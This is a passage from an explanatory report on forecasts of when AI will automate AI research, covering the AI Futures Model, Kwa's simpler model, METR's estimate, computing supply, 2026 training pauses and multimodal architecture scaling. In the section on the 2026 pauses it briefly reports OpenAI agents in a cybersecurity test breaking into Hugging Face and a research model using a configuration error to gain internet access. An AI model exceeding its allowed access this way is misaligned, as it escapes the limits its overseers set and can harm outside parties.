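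A physicist who reads the AI Futures Project later objected to the infinite horizon. He argued that a software engineer does perhaps ten years of actual engineering in a career, so an AI with a ten-year horizon would already be superhuman, and steady doubling would get there without the horizon becoming infinite. Kokotajlo replied with a toy model in which an AI starts a new task ahead of a person, but the person gains more from each extra hour and eventually overtakes it. If the AI ever gains as much per hour as the person does, the person never catches up, and no task is too long for the AI. Kokotajlo accepted that assuming a steady trend and a lower required horizon is also reasonable, and the project's new model has a setting for it.

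### The AI Futures Model

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025) presents a new model and reviews older methods, including one that compares computer hardware with the human brain. Hans Moravec used this method in 1988 to predict that AGI would arrive in 2010, and by 1999 he had moved the date to 2040. The update's preferred method is to extrapolate what AI systems can do.

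Forecasters give the model two series for the coming years, the leading company's computing power and its human workforce. The model works out the rest in a loop:

1. **Coding.** As effective compute grows, the share of coding tasks that AI can do rises along an S-curve. The model combines human and AI coding with an elasticity of substitution of about one third, so the tasks that AI can't do hold back the others.
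2. **Experiments.** Coding labour and computing power together determine how many experiments the company runs. Here the elasticity is about 0.87, so chips limit how much extra coding can help.
3. **Research taste.** AI's taste also rises with effective compute, so the company learns more from each experiment.
4. **Feedback.** What the company learns makes its algorithms more efficient, with diminishing returns. That raises effective compute, and the loop starts again.

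In the model, most of the speed-up comes from coding until the company has an Automated Coder. AI's research taste then improves enough to give the company a Superhuman AI Researcher, and better taste keeps speeding up progress after that. Since August 2026, the model has also simulated the training run a company needs before it can benefit from a better algorithm, which makes a very fast intelligence explosion less likely.

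The table shows some of the inputs that affect the date most.

| Input | Values used | Main basis | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current doubling time of the time horizon | 5.5 months, later 4 to 4.5 | METR's measurements | The whole schedule |
| Whether each doubling gets easier | A range that includes "no" | Judgement | The Automated Coder's date, by up to two decades |
| Horizon needed for an Automated Coder | Kokotajlo: 3 years, later 1 year. Lifland: 125 years | Judgement | 28 months between 1 and 125 years, at four months per doubling |
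| Pace of research with unlimited coding labour | 2 to 201 times the pace without it | Judgement | How much automated coding can achieve by itself |
| How fast AI's research taste improves | Kokotajlo's median is 30% above Lifland's | Judgement and one early test | The wait for a Superhuman AI Researcher |

Only the doubling time comes mainly from data, and estimating it from a short period can still produce extreme results. *Over eight months of progress in two* (2026), an essay on the jump in capability at Claude Mythos Preview, put a one-month doubling time into the model and left everything else at its default. The model then gave January 2027 as the arrival date of the Superhuman AI Researcher. The judgement about whether doublings get easier matters even more. Kwa found that this parameter alone could move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

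In *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, the Japanese technology editor 一色 (2026) reports the model's headline dates as May 2031 for the Automated Coder and July 2034 for superintelligence, about four years later than in *AI 2027*. He attributes the delay to limits on electricity, data centres and chips. The model represents those limits as slower growth in computing power, but they can't explain the whole delay, because the coding mistake alone had made the old dates nine months too early.

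### Kwa's simpler model

Kwa built his METR model in February 2026, in about 15 hours, partly because he distrusted forecasts that depend so heavily on the shape of the time-horizon trend. It leaves out time horizons altogether and has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. The core of it is three equations:

rate of change of *S* = *R* × *S*^(1 − *β*)

*R* = (*L*/(1 − *f*))^*α* × *C*^*ζ*

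ln(*f*/(1 − *f*)) = *v* × ln(*C* × *S*/*E*)

*S* is the efficiency of algorithms, *R* is research output, *L* is the number of human researchers and *C* is computing power. The exponents *α* and *ζ* set how much labour and compute each contribute, and *β* sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. *f* is the share of research tasks that AI can do. It reaches one half when effective compute, *C* × *S*, equals *E*, and it rises faster when *v* is larger. Dividing *L* by 1 − *f* applies his formula for labour uplift.

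Kwa's ranges allow a rough calculation by hand. He puts *f* between 25% and 50% in January 2026, and 1/*v* between 1.5 and 4.2. The table assumes that effective compute keeps growing 13-fold a year, his starting rate.

| Case | *f* in January 2026 | 1/*v* | Growth in effective compute needed for 99% | Date of 99% automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 50% | 1.5 | 1,000-fold | September 2028 |
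| Middle | 37.5% | 2.85 | 2 million-fold | September 2031 |
| Slow | 25% | 4.2 | 24 billion-fold | Spring 2035 |

Kwa's note gives a median of late 2032 in its summary and mid-2032 further down. Both dates are somewhat later than the one in the middle row. In his simulation, the number of researchers doubles each year until 2029 and then grows by 10% a year. Compute growth also slows after 2029, and ideas get steadily harder to find. AI's help with research offsets only part of these effects.

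Kwa chose three assumptions to be conservative: that algorithmic efficiency can't accelerate without more labour or compute, that AI never automates the last of the work, and that researchers can't work around tasks AI can't do. His formula for *R*, however, makes the date earlier, because it lets compute replace labour more easily than the AI Futures Model does. In his sensitivity analysis, the date depended most on *β* and *v*. Kwa says that 99% automation would be delayed beyond 2036 only if automation is slow and returns also diminish steeply. He suspects that any reasonable model will give a Superhuman AI Researcher before then unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it.

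That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. He says the parameter ranges are educated guesses based on other timeline models and conversations with colleagues, so the models agree partly because his draws on the others. He also can't check the model against the past, because AI automated very little research before 2025.

### Why the dates are years apart

In spring 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder was mid-2028, Lifland's was mid-2030, and Kwa's for 99% automation was late 2032. The three largely agreed on how fast chips and algorithms were improving.

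Some of the difference comes from using different milestones. A company that has automated its coding may still need people for much of its research, whereas the 99% automation milestone covers all of that research. The ceiling of the automation curve also matters a lot. It is 105% in the AI Futures Model, a figure Kwa finds somewhat arbitrary, and 100% in his own model. If each ceiling is applied to the middle case in his table, the curve with the 105% ceiling reaches full automation 21 months before the curve with the 100% ceiling reaches 99%. Measurements made when a curve is only halfway up can't show which ceiling is right.

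Lifland and Kokotajlo used the same model, but their dates differ by two years. This is mostly because one required a horizon of 125 years and the other a horizon of one year, and because they expected later doublings to become easier by different amounts.

### Revisions from 2025 to 2026

| Published | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | First forecast for *AI 2027* | Superhuman coder: 2030 (Lifland), 2028 (Jurkovic) |
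| December 2025 | The AI Futures Model replaces both earlier models | Automated Coder: late 2029 (Kokotajlo), early 2032 (Lifland) |
| April 2026 | Faster time-horizon trend | Automated Coder: mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| August 2026 | Uplift and revenue added as anchors | Automated Coder: November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead), January 2030 (Lifland) |
| 10 November 2026 | METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic | Superhuman AI Researcher: likely in 2027 (all authors) |

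The last row uses a harder milestone, so the November revision was larger than the dates suggest. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. Mowshowitz quotes Lifland as saying his own median moved from about 2030 to 2027.

The April revision combined new data with a change of judgement. According to the AI Futures Project, new models had continued the fast trend, and METR's larger task suite made that trend steeper. Kokotajlo also cut the horizon he required from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. His median moved by a year and a half, and at his new doubling time that cut accounts for about six months of the change.

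By August, Lifland and colleagues had found two alternatives to the time horizon for deciding how capable an Automated Coder has to be. One extrapolates the gain from coding uplift. The other uses revenue, which they reason should rise with capability because customers pay more for AI that can do more. The leading AI developer's annual revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so they extend that relationship to the revenue they guess the company will have when it has an Automated Coder.

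Suppose the leading developer earns $60 billion a year and the revenue guess for an Automated Coder is $600 billion. The index then has to rise by 15 points, which takes about a year at the recent rate. If the right figure is $1.8 trillion, three times the guess, the wait grows by only about six months. A bigger problem is that revenue can rise without capability improving, for example when a company uses more of its chips to serve customers or raises its margins. The December update did not use revenue, partly because nobody knew what level would correspond to AGI, and the level for an Automated Coder is also a guess.

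Kokotajlo was struck that forecasts based on uplift, revenue and time horizons gave him nearly the same date for the Automated Coder, and he became somewhat more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent measurements would be, because he chose the parameters for all three forecasts, each feeds into the same simulation of compute and research, and the forecasters admit that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views. Lifland and Halstead remained far less certain. Lifland's 80% interval for the Automated Coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070 and Halstead's from January 2027 to January 2050, while Kokotajlo's ended in April 2030.

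### Grading the scenario

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their *AI 2027* predictions with events. They found that measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace by the end of 2025, while most qualitative predictions were on schedule.

| Prediction | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
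| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Central path of the April 2025 model | 1.04 times the predicted pace |
| Labour uplift from AI | Rising during 2025 | By the end of the year, about where the scenario had started |

The scenario's grade for time horizons depends on which curve counts as its prediction. Time horizons grew at only 0.66 times the pace shown in the graph Lifland and Kokotajlo originally published, which they concede contained an error. Naam objects to grading on benchmarks at all, because the horizons he calculates for real research at OpenAI and Google fall far below the scenario's curve.

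The overall figure also depends on the averaging method. Grouping the predictions by category gives 58% to 66%, while counting each prediction separately gives a mean of 75%. The newsletter Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the forecasters' own estimate, uplift was only 17% of the predicted level, and that the 65% mainly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction. In reply, the *AI 2027* side noted that revenue had since overtaken the prediction.

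The scenario puts the start of its explosion about 21 months after publication. At the graded pace of 65%, the explosion would start after 32 months, in late 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo moved that to mid-2028 because they expect growth in chips and staff to slow. By August 2026 the grade had risen to between 70% and 90%. Some of the rise came from new data, but the forecasters had also stopped counting the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which would include the miss on SWE-bench Verified. They graded one part of the scenario for mid-2026 as a clear miss because China had not merged its AI companies' efforts into a national project.

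Three months later the same group judged that AI's effect on the pace of progress was five months ahead of the scenario. In February, this effect had been the scenario's least accurate prediction, so either AI's contribution grew very fast during 2026, or METR and the forecasters were measuring different things.

### The November forecast

Lifland and colleagues published their new forecast five days after METR's report, warning that the modelling might contain errors. It uses several methods.

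| Method | Date of a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extrapolation of AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model, if software alone can sustain the loop | During 2027 |
| Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
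| Labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The research-taste method is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model. It assumes that progress continues at its recent pace without further help from automation. One of its two dates, July and September, uses single best guesses for the parameters, and the other allows for uncertainty about them, but the summary doesn't specify which is which. Both dates are several months later than the full model's, partly because the surviving runs of the full model usually start with better taste. In the median run, AI already matched a typical researcher at a frontier company in September 2026.

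In August, the forecasters had considered this unlikely. Even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of at least 1.7 by November. They looked for the cause in both the model's parameters and its structure but reached no firm conclusion.

Kwa's model does not predict METR's estimate either. With the middle values from his ranges, AI could do about 54% of research tasks by October 2026, for a labour uplift of 2.2. His equation for *R* gives labour much less weight than compute, so this uplift raises research output by only about 20%. For METR's estimate to be right, research output must have roughly doubled. Either METR's estimate is too high, or labour matters more and automation has gone further than both models assume.

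The February 2027 date is hard to trust. The forecasters obtained it by discarding every run that did not fit METR's estimate and taking the median of the few that did. Those runs have unusual parameters, such as very fast growth in research taste, which also make the next milestones arrive quickly. If something the model leaves out explains METR's estimate, the remaining runs match it by accident and are weak evidence about 2027. Also requiring that AI was making progress 1.2 times as fast in May moves the date later.

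Filtering also treats METR's estimate as if it were exact. Suppose 4% of runs describe a fast world and 96% a slower one, and that METR would report a figure like 1.7 in 60% of fast worlds but also, by mistake, in 10% of slower ones. The chance of being in the fast world after reading the report is then:

0.04 × 0.6 / (0.04 × 0.6 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 20%

That is five times the earlier probability, so the report should change a forecaster's view substantially, but it is still far below the 100% that filtering implies. The result depends on how often METR would be wrong, which outsiders can hardly judge. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes one sceptic's complaint that the report "is missing too much", and notes that METR depends on Anthropic's cooperation for access.

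Lifland and colleagues call METR's report their biggest source but not their only one, and the extrapolations of staff surveys and automation levels don't depend on it. But both extrapolations use Anthropic's own data. If Anthropic is unusual, or its staff and its models overrate AI's contribution, most of the methods in the table will be wrong in the same direction.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that the forecast credits AI with too much of the speed-up, though he had largely accepted METR's findings in an earlier explainer. He points out that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in the compute used for experiments. A company whose researchers have become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. In a model by Greenblatt, doubling the usual growth of experiment compute makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast,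 with no change in how much AI helps. If that happened at Anthropic, it would reduce METR's total speed-up from 1.9 times to about 1.5 times, before estimating how much of the remainder is due to AI.

Tadepalli also tests the staff reports by asking what they would imply. In Greenblatt's model, AI's labour alone gets close to METR's estimate only if each researcher works about seven times as fast. At that speed, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experiment compute, to losing its frontier models. Tadepalli doubts that the researchers would agree. When OpenAI asked its own staff a similar question, the median researcher would have given up 40% of headcount or 30% of the team's compute to use the latest models instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies researchers work about 1.3 times as fast, which speeds up overall progress by only 10% to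 12%.

The OpenAI answers understate AI's total contribution because their baseline, GPT-5.2, was already a capable coding model. But GPT-5.2 dates from late 2025, close to the point from which METR measures Anthropic's acceleration, so the comparison is fairer than it looks. The OpenAI answers still come from a survey, and from a different company. Tadepalli expects the true effect to be only slightly higher.

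Another of his objections concerns what happens after a Superhuman AI Researcher is built. Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. In their model, getting from the first milestone to the second mostly takes more AI research. People who expect a long delay usually argue that AI will need data from fields outside AI research, which takes time to collect. METR measured only the pace of Anthropic's AI research, so its report gives these people no reason to change their minds.

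## How computing supply and deliberate slowdowns move the date

Lifland and colleagues expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 only if nobody deliberately slows development. Most forecasts of AI R&D automation also assume that computing power keeps growing quickly. By December 2026 there was some reason to doubt both assumptions. The price of computing power had jumped that spring after years of decline, and Anthropic had postponed its next large training run.

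### How fast computing power can grow

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, is the most detailed projection of computing supply. It extends the trends of 2025 to the end of the decade.

| Input | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Computation in the largest training runs | 4 to 5 times |
| Revenue of frontier companies | 3 times |
| Size of general-purpose training datasets | 2.7 times |
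| Installed capacity of leading AI chips | 2.3 times |
| Power for frontier AI | 2.1 times |

At these rates, the largest models of 2030 would take 1,000 times as much computation to train as those of 2025. The chips for such a run would cost about $200 billion, nearly 1% of American GDP, and would need gigawatts of power. Epoch AI found no single compelling reason why this growth must stop before 2030. Companies can spread a run over several data centres if one site can't supply enough power, and they can use AI-generated data when good human text runs short. Epoch AI thinks the most likely causes of a slowdown are nervous investors, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy.

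One of Epoch's own figures suggests that the last part of this growth will be hard. Training runs are growing about twice as fast as the stock of chips, which is possible because a single run in 2025 used only about 2.5% of the installed capacity. But at 2.3 times a year, the stock grows only 64-fold in five years. A run 1,000 times as large would then need about 39% of all the leading AI chips in the world, unless it lasted longer than today's runs. Several companies compete for those chips and also need them to serve customers. So by around 2030, training runs will probably have to grow more slowly, at a rate closer to that of the chip stock.

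In 2026, money looked less likely to run out than Epoch's projection required. By Todd's count, frontier companies' revenue (excluding Google's Gemini) grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November, which would pay for about 40% of Epoch's 2030 cluster.

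Prices are a better sign of scarcity. The price of computing power used to fall about 30% a year, but Todd found that it rose 30% over four months in early 2026. A company that rents chips on a fixed budget gets 1.4 times as much computation after a 30% fall in price, but only 0.77 times as much after a 30% rise. Todd wasn't sure whether the rise was temporary. If it lasts, spending will have to grow much faster for computing power to keep growing as it did before.

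### What slower growth does to a date

A milestone that requires 1,000 times today's effective compute is three years away if effective compute grows tenfold a year, and 4.3 years away (ln(1,000)/ln(5)) if it grows fivefold a year. Slower growth in either physical compute or algorithmic efficiency can cause this delay of about a year and a quarter.

| Growth in computing power | Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Growth in effective compute | Years to 1,000-fold |
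|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times a year | 5 times a year | 10 times a year | 3.0 |
| None | 5 times a year | 5 times a year | 4.3 |
| 2 times a year | 2.5 times a year | 5 times a year | 4.3 |
| None | 2.5 times a year | 2.5 times a year | 7.5 |

Chips account for the whole difference between the first two rows. If efficiency grows fivefold, as Kwa assumes, even a complete freeze in computing power delays the date by only 15 or 16 months. But researchers need chips for experiments, and Epoch AI cites some evidence that better algorithms depend on growing compute. A freeze would therefore probably slow algorithmic progress as well, putting the company somewhere between the second row and the last.

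Slower growth in computing supply can delay a near milestone less than a distant one. If a milestone requires a tenfold increase in computing, a drop from tenfold to fivefold annual growth delays it by five months. In spring 2026 Todd thought that an intelligence explosion would come in three to four years on existing trends, or in one to two years if progress accelerated. Chip supply in 2029 matters for the three-to-four-year forecast, but mostly not for someone who expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027.

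### Gains that companies can collect only once

The philosopher Toby Ord expects progress to slow noticeably from 2027. He argues that recent gains came from kinds of scaling that companies can't repeat.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a company uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards a model for finishing tasks, and raises that share to 50% over two years. This multiplies the compute for reinforcement learning by 50 without any new chips, but the company can't repeat that increase because a share can't exceed 100%. If overall effective compute also grows 13-fold a year, as in Kwa's model, then the effective compute behind reinforcement learning doubles about 6.5 times a year while the share is rising and 3.7 times a year afterwards. If every doubling adds the same amount of capability, this source of progress slows by over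 40%. A forecaster who fitted a line to the first two years would not predict the slowdown.

Algorithms keep getting more efficient, so a scale-up that is unaffordable today gets cheaper. With efficiency growing fivefold a year, the equivalent of another 50-fold scale-up takes about 2.4 years on the same chips, or a year and a half with Kwa's growth in chips added. Progress would therefore continue, but more slowly than before.

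METR found that Anthropic's progress nearly doubled in speed without faster growth in training compute. This is also evidence against Ord's argument, but it isn't decisive, because a company could have got a one-off gain by moving the same compute from one kind of training to another. Todd suspects that Claude Mythos Preview came from an unusually large training run, and growth from such a run would also be hard to repeat. Ord's argument is a good reason to widen a forecast towards later dates, but it gives little reason to expect progress to stop.

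### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes what the company stopped in response, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the date the largest run restarted. A second pause followed in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. That pause ended on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

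| What OpenAI stopped | How long |
|---|---|
| Running frontier models in research clusters with code execution or internet tools | Limited code execution returned fairly quickly, and other work returned case by case |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Training of the most capable models, after the September incident | Until 1 October, so less than a month |

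Other work continued during the summer pauses, so a two-week pause delayed OpenAI's progress by less than two weeks. The new safeguards may cause a longer delay. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute (computation for running models) that it monitors. If that overhead applied to all of a company's computing power, and that power was growing 2.6-fold a year, the company would fall about ten weeks behind its earlier path and stay that far behind. OpenAI's actual delay is smaller because it doesn't monitor everything.

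Anthropic took a different public position that August. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic saw no need for a pause on its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report.

A month later its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing down. One reason was that AI's growing ability to build its successors had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. The other was that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do with greater abilities. He proposed outside evaluators inside every frontier company, then limits agreed among companies in democracies, then coordination with authoritarian governments. Amodei wrote that "if slowing down bought us even an extra year or two" before models became critically capable, companies could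 use the time to greatly reduce the risk. He didn't promise a delay of that length, and he said that pacing did not mean halting training.

### From an extra year to six weeks

The delays since October are much shorter. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) still calls a full stop "infeasible and undesirable", but proposes a law that would include speed limits on self-improvement. The same day, he announced that Anthropic had postponed its next frontier model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that the delay is six weeks or more, from November to January, and that no security incident prompted it.

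Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that Anthropic may extend the delay, and that Amodei presents his company's measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. Smaller research projects continue in the meantime, and UA.News says they will make up for part of the lost time. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 people, including some leaders of its capabilities work, to safety and security. If that transfer lasts, it could matter as much to a forecaster as the six-week delay.

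Outsiders can't check any of this. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post on techtrenches.dev, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus. Because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, the author still believes that Anthropic moved something, which seems sensible.

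Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable, Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days after training a much more capable model, with an exception for safety work.

Two weeks of waiting doesn't mean two weeks of delay, because researchers can go on using the previous model. If the old model makes progress 1.6 times as fast as it would be without AI and the new one makes it 1.7 times as fast, the loss is:

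14 × (1 − 1.6/1.7) ≈ 0.8 days

Under the same assumptions, a 90-day wait delays progress by about five days. If the new model instead raised the pace from 1.7 to 3, a 14-day wait would delay progress by six days and a 90-day wait by 39. The rule causes almost no delay now and would cause longer delays when each new model sped up research a great deal, which is presumably its purpose. Even then, it would mostly delay what comes after a Superhuman AI Researcher, because a company reaches that milestone when it trains one, whether or not it may use it yet.

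OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, also from 30 November, argues for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A limit that high would hardly affect when AI takes over AI research.

Competition limits how much one company can delay progress by itself. Suppose the leader is four months ahead of its nearest rival and stops for a year. The rival catches up after four months and continues, so the milestone arrives four months late instead of twelve. According to techtrenches.dev, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably given up much of a several-month lead by holding back Claude Mythos from February to June. Holding back a release doesn't slow research inside the company, so it has little direct effect on these dates. Delaying the milestone by a year or two would therefore require binding rules or an agreement that covers every company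 near the front.

### Turning a conditional forecast into an overall one

Lifland and colleagues forecast what will happen without a substantial slowdown, but in the same post they urge an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Their forecast would not be wrong if such a pause delayed the milestone to 2030.

Turning a conditional forecast like this into an all-things-considered one, which allows for people choosing to go slower, requires a probability for each length of delay. With a six-month delay, the chance of arrival by the end of 2027 equals the conditional forecast's chance of arrival by the middle of 2027. The overall chance is the sum of the shifted chances, each multiplied by the probability of its delay. The numbers below are invented and give a 60% probability to no delay, 25% to six months and 15% to two years.

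| Milestone reached by | No delay | Six-month delay | Two-year delay | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 60% | 25% | 0% | 42% |
| Middle of 2028 | 72% | 60% | 0% | 58% |
| End of 2028 | 80% | 72% | 5% | 67% |
| End of 2029 | 88% | 84% | 60% | 83% |

The median moves from about November 2027 to about March 2028. By the end of 2029 the two forecasts nearly match, because most of the delays have ended.

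Companies slowed down in 2026 because their models had become alarming, so the probability of delay should be higher in scenarios where the milestone would otherwise come soonest. If the probabilities in those scenarios were 40% for no delay, 35% for a six-month delay and 25% for a two-year delay, the chance of reaching the milestone by the end of 2027 would be 33% instead of 42%.

A reader also has to decide what counts as "substantial". Delays of a few weeks are already happening, and trends measured through the autumn of 2026 include some of their effect, so subtracting these delays from the trends would count that effect twice. Delays of a year or more are harder to judge. Lotz reports growing calls in Washington for new restrictions, but also that both companies acknowledge that slowing down would put them at a competitive disadvantage. As of early December, no law or agreement required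 anyone to stop. The 15% chance of a two-year delay is a guess. Raising it to 40%, and lowering the chance of no delay by the same amount, moves the median to early 2029.

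## Whether new architectures are needed, and how long multimodal ones take to scale

Most forecasts of automated AI research assume that companies can achieve it by improving the kind of model they already have. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence. If the same limit applies to AI research, companies will first need a new architecture, or network design, and then time to scale it up. Some proposed alternatives would learn from video and physical action as well as text, so the history of multimodal models gives some idea of how long scaling might take.

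### Joining parts or training one network

A multimodal architecture is a design for a model that handles several kinds of data, such as text, images, sound, video or a robot's actions. Some of these models take in images but output only text, while others can also produce images or sound.

Most developers build a multimodal model by joining a finished language model to a separately trained vision encoder, a network that turns an image into lists of numbers. They then train the two together until the language model can use the encoder's output. Reusing an expensive language model saves money. The drawback is that the two parts were first trained on different data and with different objectives.

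The alternative is native multimodal training, where one network learns from all types of data from the start. *More Than Seeing* (2026) describes a version that splits each image into small patches, places them among the words in a single sequence, and trains the network to predict the text.

### What the scaling studies found

An architecture is scalable if its loss falls predictably as developers add computing power and data. Loss measures how badly a model predicts its data. According to *NaViL* (2025), researchers first found such scaling laws for text, then for images, and later for models that combine text, images and speech.

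Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, trained 457 models to find out whether native training scales as well as text-only training. They fitted this formula:

loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*

*N* is the number of parameters (the network's adjustable settings), *D* is the amount of training data, and *E* is the loss that would remain no matter how large *N* and *D* became. With each computing budget split well between *N* and *D*, loss fell in proportion to compute^−0.049, so ten times the compute lowered it by about 11%. The exponent for GPT-3, which was trained only on text, was −0.048.

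When Shukor and colleagues trained multimodal models with and without a separate vision encoder from scratch, the separate encoder gave no inherent advantage. Their scaling law predicted the loss of models with 8 billion parameters, larger than any used to fit it, to within about 0.6%. Frontier models are much larger, and the researchers leave open whether the law holds at extreme sizes.

Learning from images takes some compute away from learning language, but not much. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (Wu, Wu et al., 2026) estimates how much extra compute a model trained on both images and text from the start needs to predict text as well as a text-only model. Models process data in units called tokens. With one token of mixed image-and-text data for every ten tokens of plain text, the model needs 4.7% more compute, and with three for every ten it needs 16.9% more. A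 company whose compute grows 2.6-fold a year would add that 16.9% in about two months.

Two studies from autumn 2026 extend these laws. *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* adds audio, using models of up to 8.3 billion parameters. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* covers when to introduce images, from the start of training to long after the model has learned language.

The studies all find that loss is predictable, but they differ on how to minimize it. They differ most on sparse models, which use only part of the network for each token. The table shows what each study's exponents imply for a thousandfold increase in compute.

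| Models | Growth in parameters used per token | Growth in training data |
|---|---|---|
| Shukor and colleagues, ordinary | 38-fold | 26-fold |
| Shukor and colleagues, sparse | 12-fold | 93-fold |
| Wu and colleagues, sparse, judged on text | 89-fold | 11-fold |

Two studies of sparse models disagree about how to use extra compute. One recommends using most of it to train on more data, and the other recommends using most of it for a larger network. The studies used different sparse designs and different data, which may explain the conflict. A company therefore has to do its own scaling study before a run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars, rather than rely on a published recipe.

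### From first paper to frontier product

The AI Futures Model and Kwa's METR model both treat new architectures as part of general growth in algorithmic efficiency, so neither estimates how long a new architecture takes to develop. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, reviews expert surveys, prediction markets, compute-based models and scenarios, but these methods forecast when AGI will arrive, not how long an architecture takes to develop. A rough estimate of development time has to come from past cases.

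| Architecture | First paper | First large-scale demonstration | First frontier product | Paper to product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, the design behind today's language models | June 2017 | GPT-3, May 2020 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 65 months |
| Sparse language model (mixture of experts) | January 2017 | Google's GShard, June 2020 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | 85 months |
| Vision encoder joined to a large language model | June 2021 | DeepMind's Flamingo, April 2022 | GPT-4 with image input, September 2023 | 27 months |
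| One network trained on text and images | January 2022 | Gemini 1.0, December 2023 | Gemini 1.0, December 2023 | 23 months |

The two multimodal designs took about two years to scale, while the transformer and the sparse language model took five to seven. The multimodal designs were probably faster because they were variations on the transformer. Their developers already had suitable chips, software and training methods, as well as customers waiting for a better chatbot. An architecture that replaced the transformer would have fewer of these advantages.

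If an architecture first published in December 2026 took 23 to 85 months to reach a frontier product, it would do so between November 2028 and January 2034. This range is only a rough guide, because it comes from four cases and depends on which product is counted as the first to use each architecture. GPT-3 was available to paying developers long before ChatGPT, and counting from its June 2020 launch would shorten the transformer's interval to 36 months. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's design, so its place in the table is a guess. GPT-4 may also have been a sparse model, a year before Google confirmed that Gemini 1.5 Pro was one.

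The table also contains only successes. In June 2022, LeCun proposed his own alternative, a system that learns to predict abstract descriptions of what will happen next instead of words or pixels. More than four years later, no leading company's flagship model is known to use it. Most proposed architectures never reach a frontier product, so the average wait for a promising idea is longer than the table suggests. But the architecture that companies turn out to need may already be several years old.

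### Which steps AI can shorten

AI can do much of the early work. Researchers have to write the code for a new design, then run ablations, which are small experiments that remove or change one component at a time to see what it contributes. Even if all 457 of Shukor and colleagues' models had been as large as their biggest sparse ones, training them would have taken less than two days on 100,000 H100 chips running at 40% of their theoretical speed. For a company with that many chips, the slow parts of the study would be writing the code, setting up the runs and interpreting the results, and agents already help with all three.

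But the design that does best in small experiments may not do best at full size. In the same study, sparse models clearly beat ordinary ones when both were small, but the gap gradually closed as the models grew. Networks without a separate vision encoder also lost most of their early lead. An agent could run thousands of small ablations over a weekend and still choose a design whose advantage disappears at full size.

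A company has to train larger models to find out whether an architecture scales, and AI can do little to shorten that training. If each full-scale run takes at least three months, three runs take at least nine months unless the company has enough chips to do them at the same time. AI could reduce the number of runs by better predicting large-scale results. With AI's help, an architecture that builds on the transformer might take one year to scale instead of two, but this is a guess that can't be checked against any past case.

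### The case for a new architecture

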